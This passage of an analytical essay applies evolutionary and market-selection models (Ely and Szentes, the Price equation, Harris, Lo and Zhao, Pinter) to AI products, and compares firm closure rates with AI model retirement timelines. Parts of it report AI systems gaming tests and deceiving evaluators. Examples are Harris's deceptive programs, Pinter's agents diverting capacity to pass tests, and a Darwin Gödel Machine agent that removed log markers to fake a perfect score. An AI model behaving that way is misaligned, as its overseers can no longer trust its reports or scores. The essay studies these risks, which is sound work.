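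min{f(e), h} new machines and f(e) − min{f(e), h} consumption goods.

Machines last one period, so an efficient machine replaces itself exactly once (h = 1). In an invented example, 100 efficient machines make three units of output each. Of the 300 units, 100 replace the machines and 200 go to consumers. If a copying error then produces a machine with h = 1.1, that machine makes 1.1 copies of itself and 1.9 consumption goods with the same electricity. Consumers would hardly notice one such machine, but all its descendants would inherit the flaw. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a small number of altered machines can't outgrow the rest.

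### Buyers who can read the software

If buyers can read h, machines with different programs can have different prices. Suppose an efficient machine sells for $1, the same as a consumption good, and a machine with h above 1 sells for nothing. In the illustration, the electricity for one machine costs $2. A firm that fully powers a machine with h = 1.1 earns $1.90 from consumption goods and nothing from the copies, so it loses 10 cents even if it got the machine for free. Ely and Szentes prove that, at these prices, no firm will give a machine with h above 1 enough electricity to make more than one copy. Such machines therefore can't spread, even if no firm cares about consumers.

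Being able to read the software allows the market to have prices that limit the spread of self-promoting machines, but it doesn't guarantee those prices. If every machine sold for $1 whatever its program, the market would still be in equilibrium. The firm with the flawed machine would earn $1.90 from consumption goods and $1.10 from copies, the same $3 as everyone else. It would therefore have no reason to cut the power, and the flawed machines would multiply.

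### Buyers who see only results

If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and receives the same amount of electricity. A machine with h = 1.1 then leaves 10% more copies per generation than an efficient one. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce nothing but machines. If the electricity in the illustration can sustain at most 400 machines, each making just one unit of output, those 400 machines replace themselves forever. A machine that made anything for consumers would leave less than one copy and die out.

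Every firm in this equilibrium maximizes profit. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so firms earn nothing, and the consumers who own the firms have nothing to consume. The selection that Blume and Easley studied would not help, because there are no badly run firms to remove. A market of only profit-maximizing firms can therefore keep machines that serve neither the firms' customers nor their owners.

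Real buyers usually know something about what they are buying. In Ely and Szentes's main case, they see a reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, which equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. Efficient machines produce readings between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers pay the same price anywhere in this range, because in equilibrium they believe that every machine on sale is efficient. Suppose that they respond as harshly as possible to a reading above the range and destroy all the copies. A machine with h slightly above 1 then leaves, on average,

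h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. Making more copies raises the first factor but lowers the second, because it increases the risk of detection. To see which effect is stronger, Ely and Szentes calculate how this number changes as h increases:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the density of the error, which measures how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the gain from making slightly more copies, and the second is the loss from slightly more frequent detection. At h = 1, the first term is 1, because no error is larger than a. The second is zero, because the density falls to zero at the edge of the range. A tiny increase in h therefore brings a gain with almost no loss.

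The next table gives a numerical example that is not from Ely and Szentes. It assumes that the density of errors falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at ±0.1, the largest possible errors.

| Copies made (h) | Chance of detection | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

The market stops large deviations, but a small enough deviation can still spread, however accurate the readings are. This is because a deviation one-tenth the size has one-tenth the reproductive advantage but only one-hundredth the risk of detection.

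Ely and Szentes conclude that even the slightest imperfection in transparency leads to the equilibrium without consumption. Their proof covers where the economy can settle, but not how long it takes to get there. In the illustration, a machine with h = 1.01 gains about 0.5% per generation on the efficient ones. If one machine in a thousand had this flaw, the flaw would take about 1,400 generations to spread to half of them. Errors ten times smaller would make the fastest-growing deviation spread about a hundred times more slowly. Deviations would spread faster if the market's response were less harsh, but better monitoring could still delay that equilibrium for a long time.

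The proof also depends on the distribution of the errors. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely and larger ones never happened, a machine with h = 1.01 would be detected 5% of the time and leave only about 0.96 surviving copies, so destroying the detected copies would contain it. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming the error density is continuous. The assumption is reasonable, since measurement errors seldom stop so abruptly, but it means the result does not cover every imperfection.

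A breeder could do better than the buyers in this market. Suppose a developer scrapped every machine with a reading above 1 and copied the rest to restore the numbers. With the errors in the table, half of the efficient machines would pass, but only about 40% of those with h = 1.01. The flawed machines would become rarer despite their extra copies. No individual firm has a reason to do this, because it would be scrapping machines that sell at full price. Someone managing the whole population can accept this loss to improve later generations.

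### Which assumptions hold for AI products

Ely and Szentes's result depends on four assumptions: machines build machines, their programs acquire small errors that their copies inherit, buyers see only a noisy measure of performance, and nobody can correct the programs. AI products now meet some of these assumptions much better than others.

The assumption about noisy performance fits best. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that, because of how developers train agents, nobody can be sure what an agent is optimizing. The shoe shop sees refund totals and customer complaints, not a number like h. It could compare these figures with those of other shops, but would struggle to tell a slightly wasteful agent from a run of difficult customers.

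Inheritance among AI models only partly fits Ely and Szentes's account. Copies of a model keep its flaws, but exact copying doesn't introduce the small errors the account requires. Most new variants come from deliberate and sometimes large changes, which is closer to the case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), where AI systems design their own descendants.

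The assumption that machines build machines also fits AI agents only partly. Ely and Szentes interpret it loosely enough to include AI that helps to train other AI, which is already common. However, companies still decide how many copies of a model to run, and they pay for each copy. A closer parallel to h would be an agent that advises the shoe shop on software and slightly favors products built on its own model. The shop might never notice the bias, and every sale would put more copies of the model into use.

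Developers retrain and withdraw their models, so the assumption that nobody corrects the programs does not hold. If a developer replaced the whole stock with clean machines every ten generations, the 1% deviation in the table would grow by only about 5% before each replacement. This works only if the new stock is clean, and a developer that trained the next model on the old one's outputs, or chose it using the same noisy readings, might pass the flaw on.

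Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggested other changes to the model, including letting the cost of making machines rise so that they could not keep reproducing. But the fixed supply of electricity already makes each additional machine less productive. In the illustration, this stops the growth at 400 machines, when nothing is left for consumers. The post also suggested letting people offer machines contracts, which is more promising because people in the model can do little except destroy machines they catch. But a contract would help only if a machine's behavior depended on the terms, and a machine that always makes h copies would behave the same whatever the terms were.

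*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) also studies agents that divide their output between people and their own expansion. Agents that give people more have less left for expansion, which creates evolutionary pressure against serving people. Chassang asks whether rules about how agents share and trade with one another could counteract this pressure. Unlike better prices, such rules would change how the agents treat each other and not just what buyers can see.

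### Agents whose behavior depends on profit

A machine in Ely and Szentes's model has a fixed h, so prices can affect how much electricity it gets but not what it tries to do. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that do respond to prices. Each agent divides its firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing performance tests without solving the problem behind them. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with the agent's score on the unauthorized task. Owners know this objective but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

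In this model, falling wages discourage diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so diverting another unit of capacity costs the firm more. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that affects many firms, for example if agents damage shared computer systems. Because such a disaster would reduce profits but not test scores, this risk makes diversion more attractive to the agents. With one set of illustrative numbers, the same economy can settle with about 3% of capacity diverted or about 87%, depending on how much diversion the agents expect.

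In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn a good score without doing the work. If every firm verifies more, useful production grows and wages rise, which partly cancels the benefit. More verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off if firms keep the same computing capacity. People do end up better off if firms move a little money from capacity to verification, at least when each firm starts from its most profitable mix of the two. In Ely and Szentes's model, the accuracy of the readings is given, and nobody has to pay for it.

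The number of independent decision makers also matters. If one outside provider controls the agents of many firms, it will consider two effects on its clients. Useful work raises the wages they pay, which favors diversion, but a disaster would hurt all of them, which favors useful work. Pinter finds that either effect can be stronger, so putting more firms under one controller could increase or reduce diversion. This finding applies to joint control, but firms that build agents on the same model do not necessarily hand over their decisions to its developer.

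All of Pinter's agents have the same objective, so the model can't show whether firms would switch to agents that divert less. Pinter suggests that being able to switch providers could be another source of discipline. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives one reason to be optimistic about having many different agents. If developers aim for what the user wants but err independently, their errors tend to cancel out across a large enough group, and the group's average objective comes close to the user's. Agents built on the same model are likely to share many errors, and adding more such agents would do little to cancel out the shared errors.

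## Mathematical models of evolution when new variants are designed

Ely and Szentes's machines changed only through small copying errors, whereas developers mostly change their models on purpose. Selection may therefore have much less influence on how AI models evolve. Biologists use the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from the effect of changes between parent and offspring. Two models from 2026 describe populations of AI systems that design or improve their own successors.

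### Separating selection from design

The short form of the Price equation, which contains only a covariance, assumes that successors are exact copies. The full equation drops that assumption:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

As before, z is a trait's value and w is the number of copies a variant leaves, or here, the factor by which its use grows. Δz is the change in the trait from a variant to its successors, and E is an average over all variants, weighted by their current shares. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Selection is the change that would occur if every successor were an exact copy. Transmission covers all other change, including any that a developer makes on purpose.

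Suppose three models share a market. The trait under selection is the proportion of users' false claims that a model agrees with. Users like agreement, so use of the most agreeable model grows fastest.

| Model | Share of use | Trait | Growth factor | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.431 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.259 |

The average trait starts at 0.24 and the average growth factor is 1.16. The covariance between growth and the trait is 0.0296, so selection alone raises the average trait by 0.0296 / 1.16, or about 0.026, to about 0.266. Suppose that every developer also replaces its model with a successor whose rate of agreeing with false claims is 0.05 lower. The second term is then −0.05, and the average falls from 0.24 to about 0.216, even though users moved toward the most agreeable model.

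Because the second term gives more weight to variants that grow faster, the average would also have barely changed if only C's developer had lowered the trait, by 0.1.

Design can therefore outweigh selection, but only for traits that developers can see and change. Suppose the developers' tests contain only obvious falsehoods, and the new models improve by 0.05 on these tests but by only 0.01 in real conversations. The average in real conversations would then rise to about 0.256, even though every developer's test results had improved. Developers can also unintentionally push in the same direction as their users. If they train the next model on users' ratings, and users rate agreement highly, both terms of the equation will be positive.

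### Blind and designed variation

Biologists can usually ignore the second term because differences between parents and offspring roughly cancel out. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains that cells copy DNA faithfully whatever it encodes, and that mutation is blind variation, arising regardless of whether it is useful. Designed variation comes from someone who expects the new version to do better, and it tends to move a trait in a consistent direction.

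However, a trait can change in a consistent direction without anyone designing the change. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the details. In a third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot enough to outweigh that preference. The average complexity of the songs fell in almost the same way in all three, although selection favored simplicity only in the first and favored complexity in the third. In the second, the songs became simpler because learners forgot details, without anyone designing simpler songs.

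A trait that becomes more common across a series of AI releases poses the same problem, because the trend alone isn't enough to tell whether buyers or developers caused it. To find out, one would need to know which model came from which, how much each successor differed from its predecessor, and how fast each model's use grew. Researchers have tried this approach on things that people make deliberately. For example, *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the Price equation to measure selection on artifacts that people modify together.

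Selection also requires models to vary in a trait, while design can change a trait they all share. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. If all three models in the example agreed with 24% of false claims, the variance would be zero, and selection would have no effect however much users enjoyed agreement. The developers could still lower the trait by 0.05. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe an older model of human culture with the same feature. People improve a habit by trial and error and pass it on, and the population soon converges on the improved habit without anyone selecting among alternatives. In a market where most agents run on a few similar models, buyers would have less influence over the traits those models share, but developers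 could still change them.

The Price equation describes a change after it has happened. It does not forecast the next one, because growth factors and design choices may differ in the next round. It also applies to almost anything. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives common methods of training neural networks from it, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends it to selection between and within groups of people and AI systems. Being able to describe AI development with this equation is therefore no evidence that AI evolves as organisms do.

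If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. This can't be negative, so selection by itself never lowers average fitness. In the example, selection raises the average growth factor from 1.16 to about 1.19. But if bad design makes each successor's growth factor 0.1 lower than its predecessor's, the average falls to about 1.09.

### Programs that design their successors

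In April 2026, Harris published a model of when bad design would have this effect. Biological mutations are random and often reversible, so biologists can treat evolution as a random walk among possible organisms. Harris replaced this walk with a tree of possible programs, in which each branch leads from a program to one it might design. Even an exact copy counts as a new point on the tree, so no line of descent returns to an earlier point.

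Each program n has a fitness fₙ, which determines how much computing power its successors receive. People set this number. The program itself determines Qₘₙ, the probability that it will design program m. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program n running in generation t, then the next generation contains

yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

of program m. In this model people control selection, because they choose f, while the programs control variation through Q.

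Harris measures a program's long-run success by its lineage, meaning all of its descendants. If one unit of program n has Zₙ(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s goes to infinity,

which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run. This can be very different from the program's own fitness. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 1.5 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1.0 and all its descendants have 1.3. A's lineage is ahead at first, but B's overtakes it in the fourth generation and keeps pulling away. Harris proves that if one part of a population has a higher long-run growth factor than the rest, it eventually takes over. He also proves that the lineage exponent can't increase from a program to its descendants, because every descendant's lineage is part of its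 ancestor's. A branch that loses some of its potential can't recover it later.

Engineers have observed the same difference between a program's own performance and that of its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built in 2025 to improve coding agents. They found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicted its potential for further improvement, so their system rates each agent by the combined performance of its descendants. A developer that always builds on its best current agent may therefore pass over another whose descendants would perform better.

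Harris gives a formula for blind variation, in which traits mutate at random around a peak of high fitness. Mutation reduces growth more on a narrow peak because more of the offspring land outside it. Suppose there are two traits, each with a mutation variance of 1, and two peaks with squared widths of 2 and 6. Mutation halves the growth of a population on the narrow peak but reduces growth on the broad peak by only a third. The population on the broad peak therefore grows faster even if the narrow peak is 20% higher. A designer who could copy the best program exactly would avoid this loss.

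### When fitness rises

Fitness need not increase in Harris's basic model, because every program might design something worse than itself. Harris therefore looked for conditions that would prevent a decline. The weaker condition is that each program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself. If f* is the highest fitness that reachable programs attain or approach, the population's long-run growth factor is at least ηf*. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, this lower bound is only 0.2, so the population could still shrink by 80% each generation. Average fitness may also rise and fall forever.

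Harris calls the stronger condition η-locking. It requires each program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If η-locking holds and fitness has a finite limit f*, average fitness converges to f*, and almost all running programs end up with fitness close to f*.

Suppose, for example, that f* is 2 and η is 0.1. Unlocked programs give at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so the unlocked group can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Once a program with a fitness of 1.9 appears, its locked copies grow by a factor of 1.9 in every generation. After 50 generations, the ratio of these copies to unlocked programs has risen by a factor of about 15. Locked copies of even fitter programs later overtake these copies in the same way. Eventually almost every running program is a locked copy,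 so the condition that secures high fitness also leaves very few programs redesigning themselves.

Developers could come close to locking by keeping their best models available with unchanged weights, but each old model would also have to remain in use and keep its growth factor. In practice, developers withdraw old models. A model's commercial success also depends on its rivals, whereas Harris's programs have fixed fitness and don't interact. Harris's tree also leaves out the merging of designs, although developers often borrow from each other.

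If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not remove bad programs. Harris constructs a population in which each new leading program is so much fitter than all earlier programs that its successors make up nearly the whole next generation. If 10% of these successors are locked copies, another 10% include the next leader, and the rest have zero fitness, then about 80% of the population is useless at any time, although average fitness still grows without limit.

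High fitness benefits people only if it comes with usefulness. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs at each fitness level changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the average across the population converges to the average at maximum fitness. That may be lower than the usefulness of slightly less fit programs. The result also doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a single bad program can cause one, since a few unfit programs may always remain.

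### Deceiving the people who allocate computing power

Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

Programs design the two parts independently, so a deceptive program is no more or less likely to produce a capable successor. With locking and a limit on fitness, the population ends up maximizing both parts, so evaluators get programs that are the most capable and also the best at deceiving them.

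Suppose capability can add up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3. Once capability reaches its maximum, a fully deceptive program grows 1.2 times as fast as an honest one, so deceptive programs would go from 1% of the population to half in about 25 generations. If deception added only 0.01, this would take about 690 generations. Like Ely and Szentes's result, the theorem gives no timescale, and people might change how they allocate computing power in the meantime.

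The theorem also assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators usually caught deceptive programs and cut their computing power, honesty would contribute more to fitness, and the same mathematics would predict an honest population. Harris has shown what happens when people unknowingly reward deception, but finding out whether they do so requires studying actual evaluators. The assumption that capability and deception are independent could also be wrong. If they are positively correlated, selecting for capability would increase deception even if deception itself added nothing to fitness.

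Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests, such as benchmarks, so that programs gain nothing by fooling human judges. He acknowledges that the programs could still learn to score well without doing the intended task.

### Learning and search compared with selection

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study how quickly a population adapts after conditions change, whereas Harris studies where it ends up. In each generation of their model, every individual takes one of two actions, only one of which works. Individuals who take that action all leave the same number of successors, and the rest leave none. Because everyone faces the same conditions, a lineage that always takes the action more likely to work dies out the first time the other one works. If the first action works with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction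 p of its members take it.

Lo and Zhao call the cost of any other behavior growth regret. For a lineage in which a fraction f take the first action, it is

R = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f)).

Regret is the lineage's expected loss of logarithmic growth per generation. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, regret is about 0.081, so the lineage typically multiplies each generation by a factor about 8% smaller than it could.

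In their main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and everyone else still behaves in the old way. Lo and Zhao compare three modes of adaptation:

- In the Darwinian mode, each lineage keeps its behavior, and the better one slowly spreads.
- In the Lamarckian mode, the old lineage also learns, and its descendants inherit what it has learned. Learning closes 10% of the gap to the best behavior in each generation.
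- In the agent-directed mode, the old lineage also creates new variants of itself before learning. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator keeps the best one.

They simulated 200,000 histories and counted the generations needed to reduce regret to 1% of its starting value.

| Mode | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
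| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

More variants always help, but the gains soon become small because no variant can close more than half of the gap. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources needed for a round of learning, five variants use the fewest resources overall here.

Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed adaptation is fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian adaptation, provided that learning closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation. Here Δ is the regret of the old behavior under the new conditions. In the example, the threshold is 7.8%, so learning that closes 10% of the gap just exceeds it. The threshold is much higher when Δ is large. If p changed from 0.1 to 0.9, learning would have to close about 83% of the gap per generation to beat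 selection, because the old lineage would shrink quickly relative to the new one.

The Darwinian mode is slow here largely because the better lineage starts rare. It takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If it started with a tenth of the population, the whole process would take about 60 generations instead of 145. Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, so they compare design with the spread of one existing behavior rather than with selection among a steady supply of random variants.

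They also assume that every designed variant moves in the right direction, which favors design. If the single variant were as likely to move away from the best behavior as toward it, and the agent had to keep it, agent-directed adaptation would take more than 15 generations instead of about six. The model is good evidence that accurate design is much faster than waiting for a rare type to spread, but it can't show how accurately real AI agents are designed.

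### Improving toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches this target as quickly as it would the right one, and creating more variants gets it there sooner. Its scores keep improving, but its regret measured against the right target never falls to zero.

Selection can eventually correct the mistake because it depends on how well agents perform, not on how the evaluator scores them. But this is slow when the mistake is small. If the best behavior is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the agent's lineage loses only about 0.5% of its growth per generation. A correct lineage that started as one in 10,000 would need about 1,800 generations to reach half of the population, or about 35 years if shops replaced their agents every week. And if every shop had tuned its agent with the same faulty evaluator, there might be no correct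 lineage to spread.

Harris's evaluators introduce an error into the selection term of the Price equation by giving more computing power to programs that deceive them. With Lo and Zhao's evaluator, the error is in the transmission term, because the evaluator steers each new version toward the wrong behavior. A market that rewarded only real results would remove the first error, but it would correct the second only as fast as the better lineages could grow.

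Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers used markers in its logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. Harris's proposal to replace human judgment with automated tests would not have prevented this, because the agent defeated an automated check.

### Testing the models on real lineages

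Harris uses proofs and invented examples, and Lo and Zhao use proofs and simulations. Neither model has yet been tested on data from a real lineage of AI systems, in a laboratory or on the market. A test would require records of which system came from which, how their traits differed, and how much people used each one.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an archive of agents that all descend from a single starting agent. Researchers could use this archive to estimate the probability that a new agent is at least as good as its parent, which is η in Harris's weaker condition. They could also check how often a designed change makes an agent worse, which never happens in Lo and Zhao's model when the evaluator has the right target. But which of these agents reproduce depends largely on benchmark scores, so the archive could not show which traits paying customers would favor.

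## Records of how often firms close and how often AI models are replaced

Harris, like Lo and Zhao, measures time in generations, and a generation could last a week or ten years. Records of real firms and models give a better idea of the pace. Governments count the businesses that close each year, and AI developers publish the dates they withdraw models.

### How long firms last

In the UK, about one business in ten closes each year. The Office for National Statistics counted 280,000 closures among 2.86 million active businesses in 2024, a rate of 9.8%. Over the previous five years, the rate ranged from 10.4% to 11.9%. Business Quarter reports 271,000 closures in 2025. *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline* (Ingham, 2026) gives the number of active businesses as 2,889,575, so the 2025 rate was about 9.4%.

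The closure rate for firms in the European Union was 8.5% in 2023, according to official figures reported by Euronews (2025). The US rate looks higher, at 13%, but it counts establishments, which are single places of business, so it includes shops closed by chains that are still trading. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) reports that 1.2 million US establishments closed permanently in 2023. It also reports that the 1.3 million that opened made up 14.2% of all establishments, which implies a total of about 9.2 million and hence the 13% closure rate.

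Most businesses that close are very small. Only about 87,000 of the UK's 280,000 closures in 2024 involved a business with two or more employees. Spain's national statistics institute, INE (2025), found that 98.3% of the enterprises that closed in 2023 had four employees or fewer. The closure of a tenth of all firms may therefore affect much less than a tenth of jobs or sales. Some closures are partly an artifact of how companies are registered. ONS attributes the low survival rate in the West Midlands largely to companies that registered in large numbers at the same address and soon disappeared.

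New businesses are the most likely to close. In the US, 49.2% of new establishments with employees survive for five years and 33.9% for ten. Of UK businesses that started in 2019, 38.4% survived for five years. The US figures imply that about 13% of the establishments still open close in each of the first five years, 7% in each of the next five and 5% in each of the five after that.

Selection could produce this pattern. Suppose half of all new firms are weak, with a 20% chance of closing each year, and half are strong, with a 5% chance. Even if no firm improves, the average risk among surviving firms falls from 12.5% to about 7% after ten years, because most of the weak firms have closed. But the risk would also fall if every firm learned from experience, so we can't tell from the pattern alone that selection caused it.

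Large companies don't show the same decline in risk with age. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It reports a half-life of about ten years whatever a company's age, so a company that had been on the market for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been there for five. Age was measured from when a company first reported sales in the database, not from its founding, and most of the weakest firms probably never entered the database. If lasting differences in quality still strongly affected which listed companies disappeared, the risk should fall with age, unless something else, such as outdated methods, made older companies more fragile.

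Many of these companies disappeared without failing. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. A company bought by a rival may keep its staff and routines under a new name. Eurostat excludes closures that result only from mergers or restructuring, so its closure rate and the half-life in Daepp and colleagues' study are based on different events.

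### Bankruptcy as a way of removing firms

Bankruptcy is the form of removal closest to what Alchian and Friedman had in mind, but it accounts for only a small part of firm turnover. EconoTimes' *UK Data Show Firms With 20 to 49 Employees Had the Highest* reports an insolvency rate of 116 per 10,000 UK businesses, about an eighth of the closure rate. An older American fact sheet, SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, lists 39,201 bankruptcies and an estimated 544,800 firm closures for 2005, a ratio of about 7%. Other owners retire, find better work or give up before they run out of money, though the prospect of bankruptcy probably causes some of these closures.

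A firm goes bankrupt when it can't pay its debts, usually after losses have used up its capital. The cause of the losses makes no difference. A shoe shop with $60,000 in reserve that loses $5,000 a month will run out of money after a year, whether its AI agent gives too many refunds, its rent has gone up or roadworks keep customers away. Bankruptcy has an advantage over a test because it can remove a firm with a fault that nobody has found or anticipated. But it also removes well-run firms that have bad luck, and it doesn't penalize firms for harm whose cost falls on someone else.

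Bankruptcy is also slow, because losses take time to add up. UK businesses less than two years old had the lowest insolvency rate, at 37 per 10,000, even though young businesses often close. Daepp and colleagues cite a similar explanation from earlier research, that some new firms are safe at first because they rely on their starting capital, and the less profitable ones become vulnerable as they spend it.

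Even a market that reliably removed unprofitable firms might not keep the most efficient ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. They could therefore distinguish physical productivity, the amount a producer makes from its inputs, from revenue productivity, the money it earns from them. Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. According to Foster and colleagues, earlier studies that linked survival to revenue productivity mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand, which move prices in opposite directions, and so underestimated how much both affect survival.

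For example, suppose two bakeries each spend $2,450 a day. One bakes 1,200 loaves and sells them for $2 each, so it loses $50 a day. The other bakes 1,000 loaves but has a better location and charges $2.50, so it makes $50. If nothing changes, the first bakery will close, even though it produces more bread from the same spending.

Economists distinguish productivity growth caused by firms closing from growth caused by improvements inside surviving firms. This resembles the Price equation's division between selection and transmission. Suppose the firms that close in a year employ 3% of workers and are 20% less productive than average. Their closure raises average productivity by about 0.6%. If the surviving firms also become 1.5% more productive, closures account for a little under a third of the total improvement. In this example, most of the improvement comes from firms changing what they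 do, although competition may cause those changes. Measuring productivity by revenue could distort the split, because an efficient firm that charged low prices would look unproductive when it closed.

### How long AI models stay in service

An AI model's service life runs from its release until its developer stops answering requests for it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for Claude models, and endoflife.date, a reference site that anyone can edit, lists their release dates. The table shows all 13 models with retirement dates between January 2025 and November 2026.

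| Claude model | Release | Retirement | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | July 11, 2023 | July 21, 2025 | 741 |
| 2.1 | Nov. 21, 2023 | July 21, 2025 | 608 |
| Sonnet 3 | March 4, 2024 | July 21, 2025 | 504 |
| Opus 3 | March 4, 2024 | Jan. 5, 2026 | 672 |
| Haiku 3 | March 13, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 768 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | June 21, 2024 | Oct. 28, 2025 | 494 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | Oct. 22, 2024 | Oct. 28, 2025 | 371 |
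| Haiku 3.5 | Oct. 22, 2024 | Feb. 19, 2026 | 485 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Feb. 24, 2025 | Feb. 19, 2026 | 360 |
| Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 389 |
| Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 389 |
| Opus 4.1 | Aug. 5, 2025 | Aug. 5, 2026 | 365 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sept. 29, 2025 | Nov. 30, 2026 | 427 |

The median service life is 485 days, or about 16 months. The five retired models from 2025 lasted only 12 to 14 months, which suggests that service lives are getting shorter. But leaving out Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which also date from 2025 and were still available in late November 2026, understates the average. Daepp and colleagues had the same difficulty with companies. They found a half-life of seven years when they counted only companies that had already disappeared, and 10 to 12 years when they included the survivors.

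OpenAI has usually kept its models for longer. endoflife.date gives GPT-4 a life of 43 months, from March 2023 to October 2026. The same site's release dates and OpenAI's announced shutdown dates give lifetimes of 32 months for GPT-4o, 21 for GPT-4.1 and 16 for GPT-5. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* scheduled two Gemini 1.5 models to retire exactly a year after their release in September 2024.

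AI models don't last nearly as long as firms. The half-life of a listed company is about seven or eight times the median lifespan of Anthropic's models, and the time it takes for half of new US establishments to close is about four times that median.

The gap between releases is much shorter than a model's service life. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and the next five Opus models followed at intervals of 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, an average of 60. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in eight steps over 467 days, an average of 58 days per step, not counting GPT-5.3, which endoflife.date lists only in coding and chat variants. At a rate of one release every two months, a developer would release about eight successors to a model that lasts 485 days, so customers can often choose between several generations from the same developer.

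### Why developers retire working models

Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones. In an email that appears in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said its 2026 shutdowns would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Neither company mentions losses in its explanation. A retired model may have been profitable to the end, although the companies' notices don't give profits for individual models.

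If an old model earns $3 an hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour to run, it makes a profit of $1 an hour. In Alchian's account, a firm with that margin could survive indefinitely. But if a new model could earn $5 an hour on the same chip, the developer would give up $2 an hour by keeping the old one. A firm goes bankrupt when its losses exhaust its capital, whereas a developer short of chips may drop a profitable model because a replacement would earn more. The developer can therefore drop a model much sooner than bankruptcy would close a firm, but the decision depends on the developer's judgment of what the replacement will earn.

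Retirement also depends heavily on age. Anthropic promises to keep most active models in service for at least a year after release. Companies in Daepp and colleagues' study disappeared at a constant rate regardless of age. If models with a median life of 485 days had done the same, about 40% would have been retired within their first year. Only one of the 13 was, five days short of a year. A schedule that gives good and bad models similar lifespans does little to select between them, however short those lifespans are.

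Customers of a firm that closes have to find another supplier. When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, it recommends one of its own newer models as the replacement and gives customers time to switch. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI usually promises six months for generally available models and three months for specialized ones, but may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks before switching.

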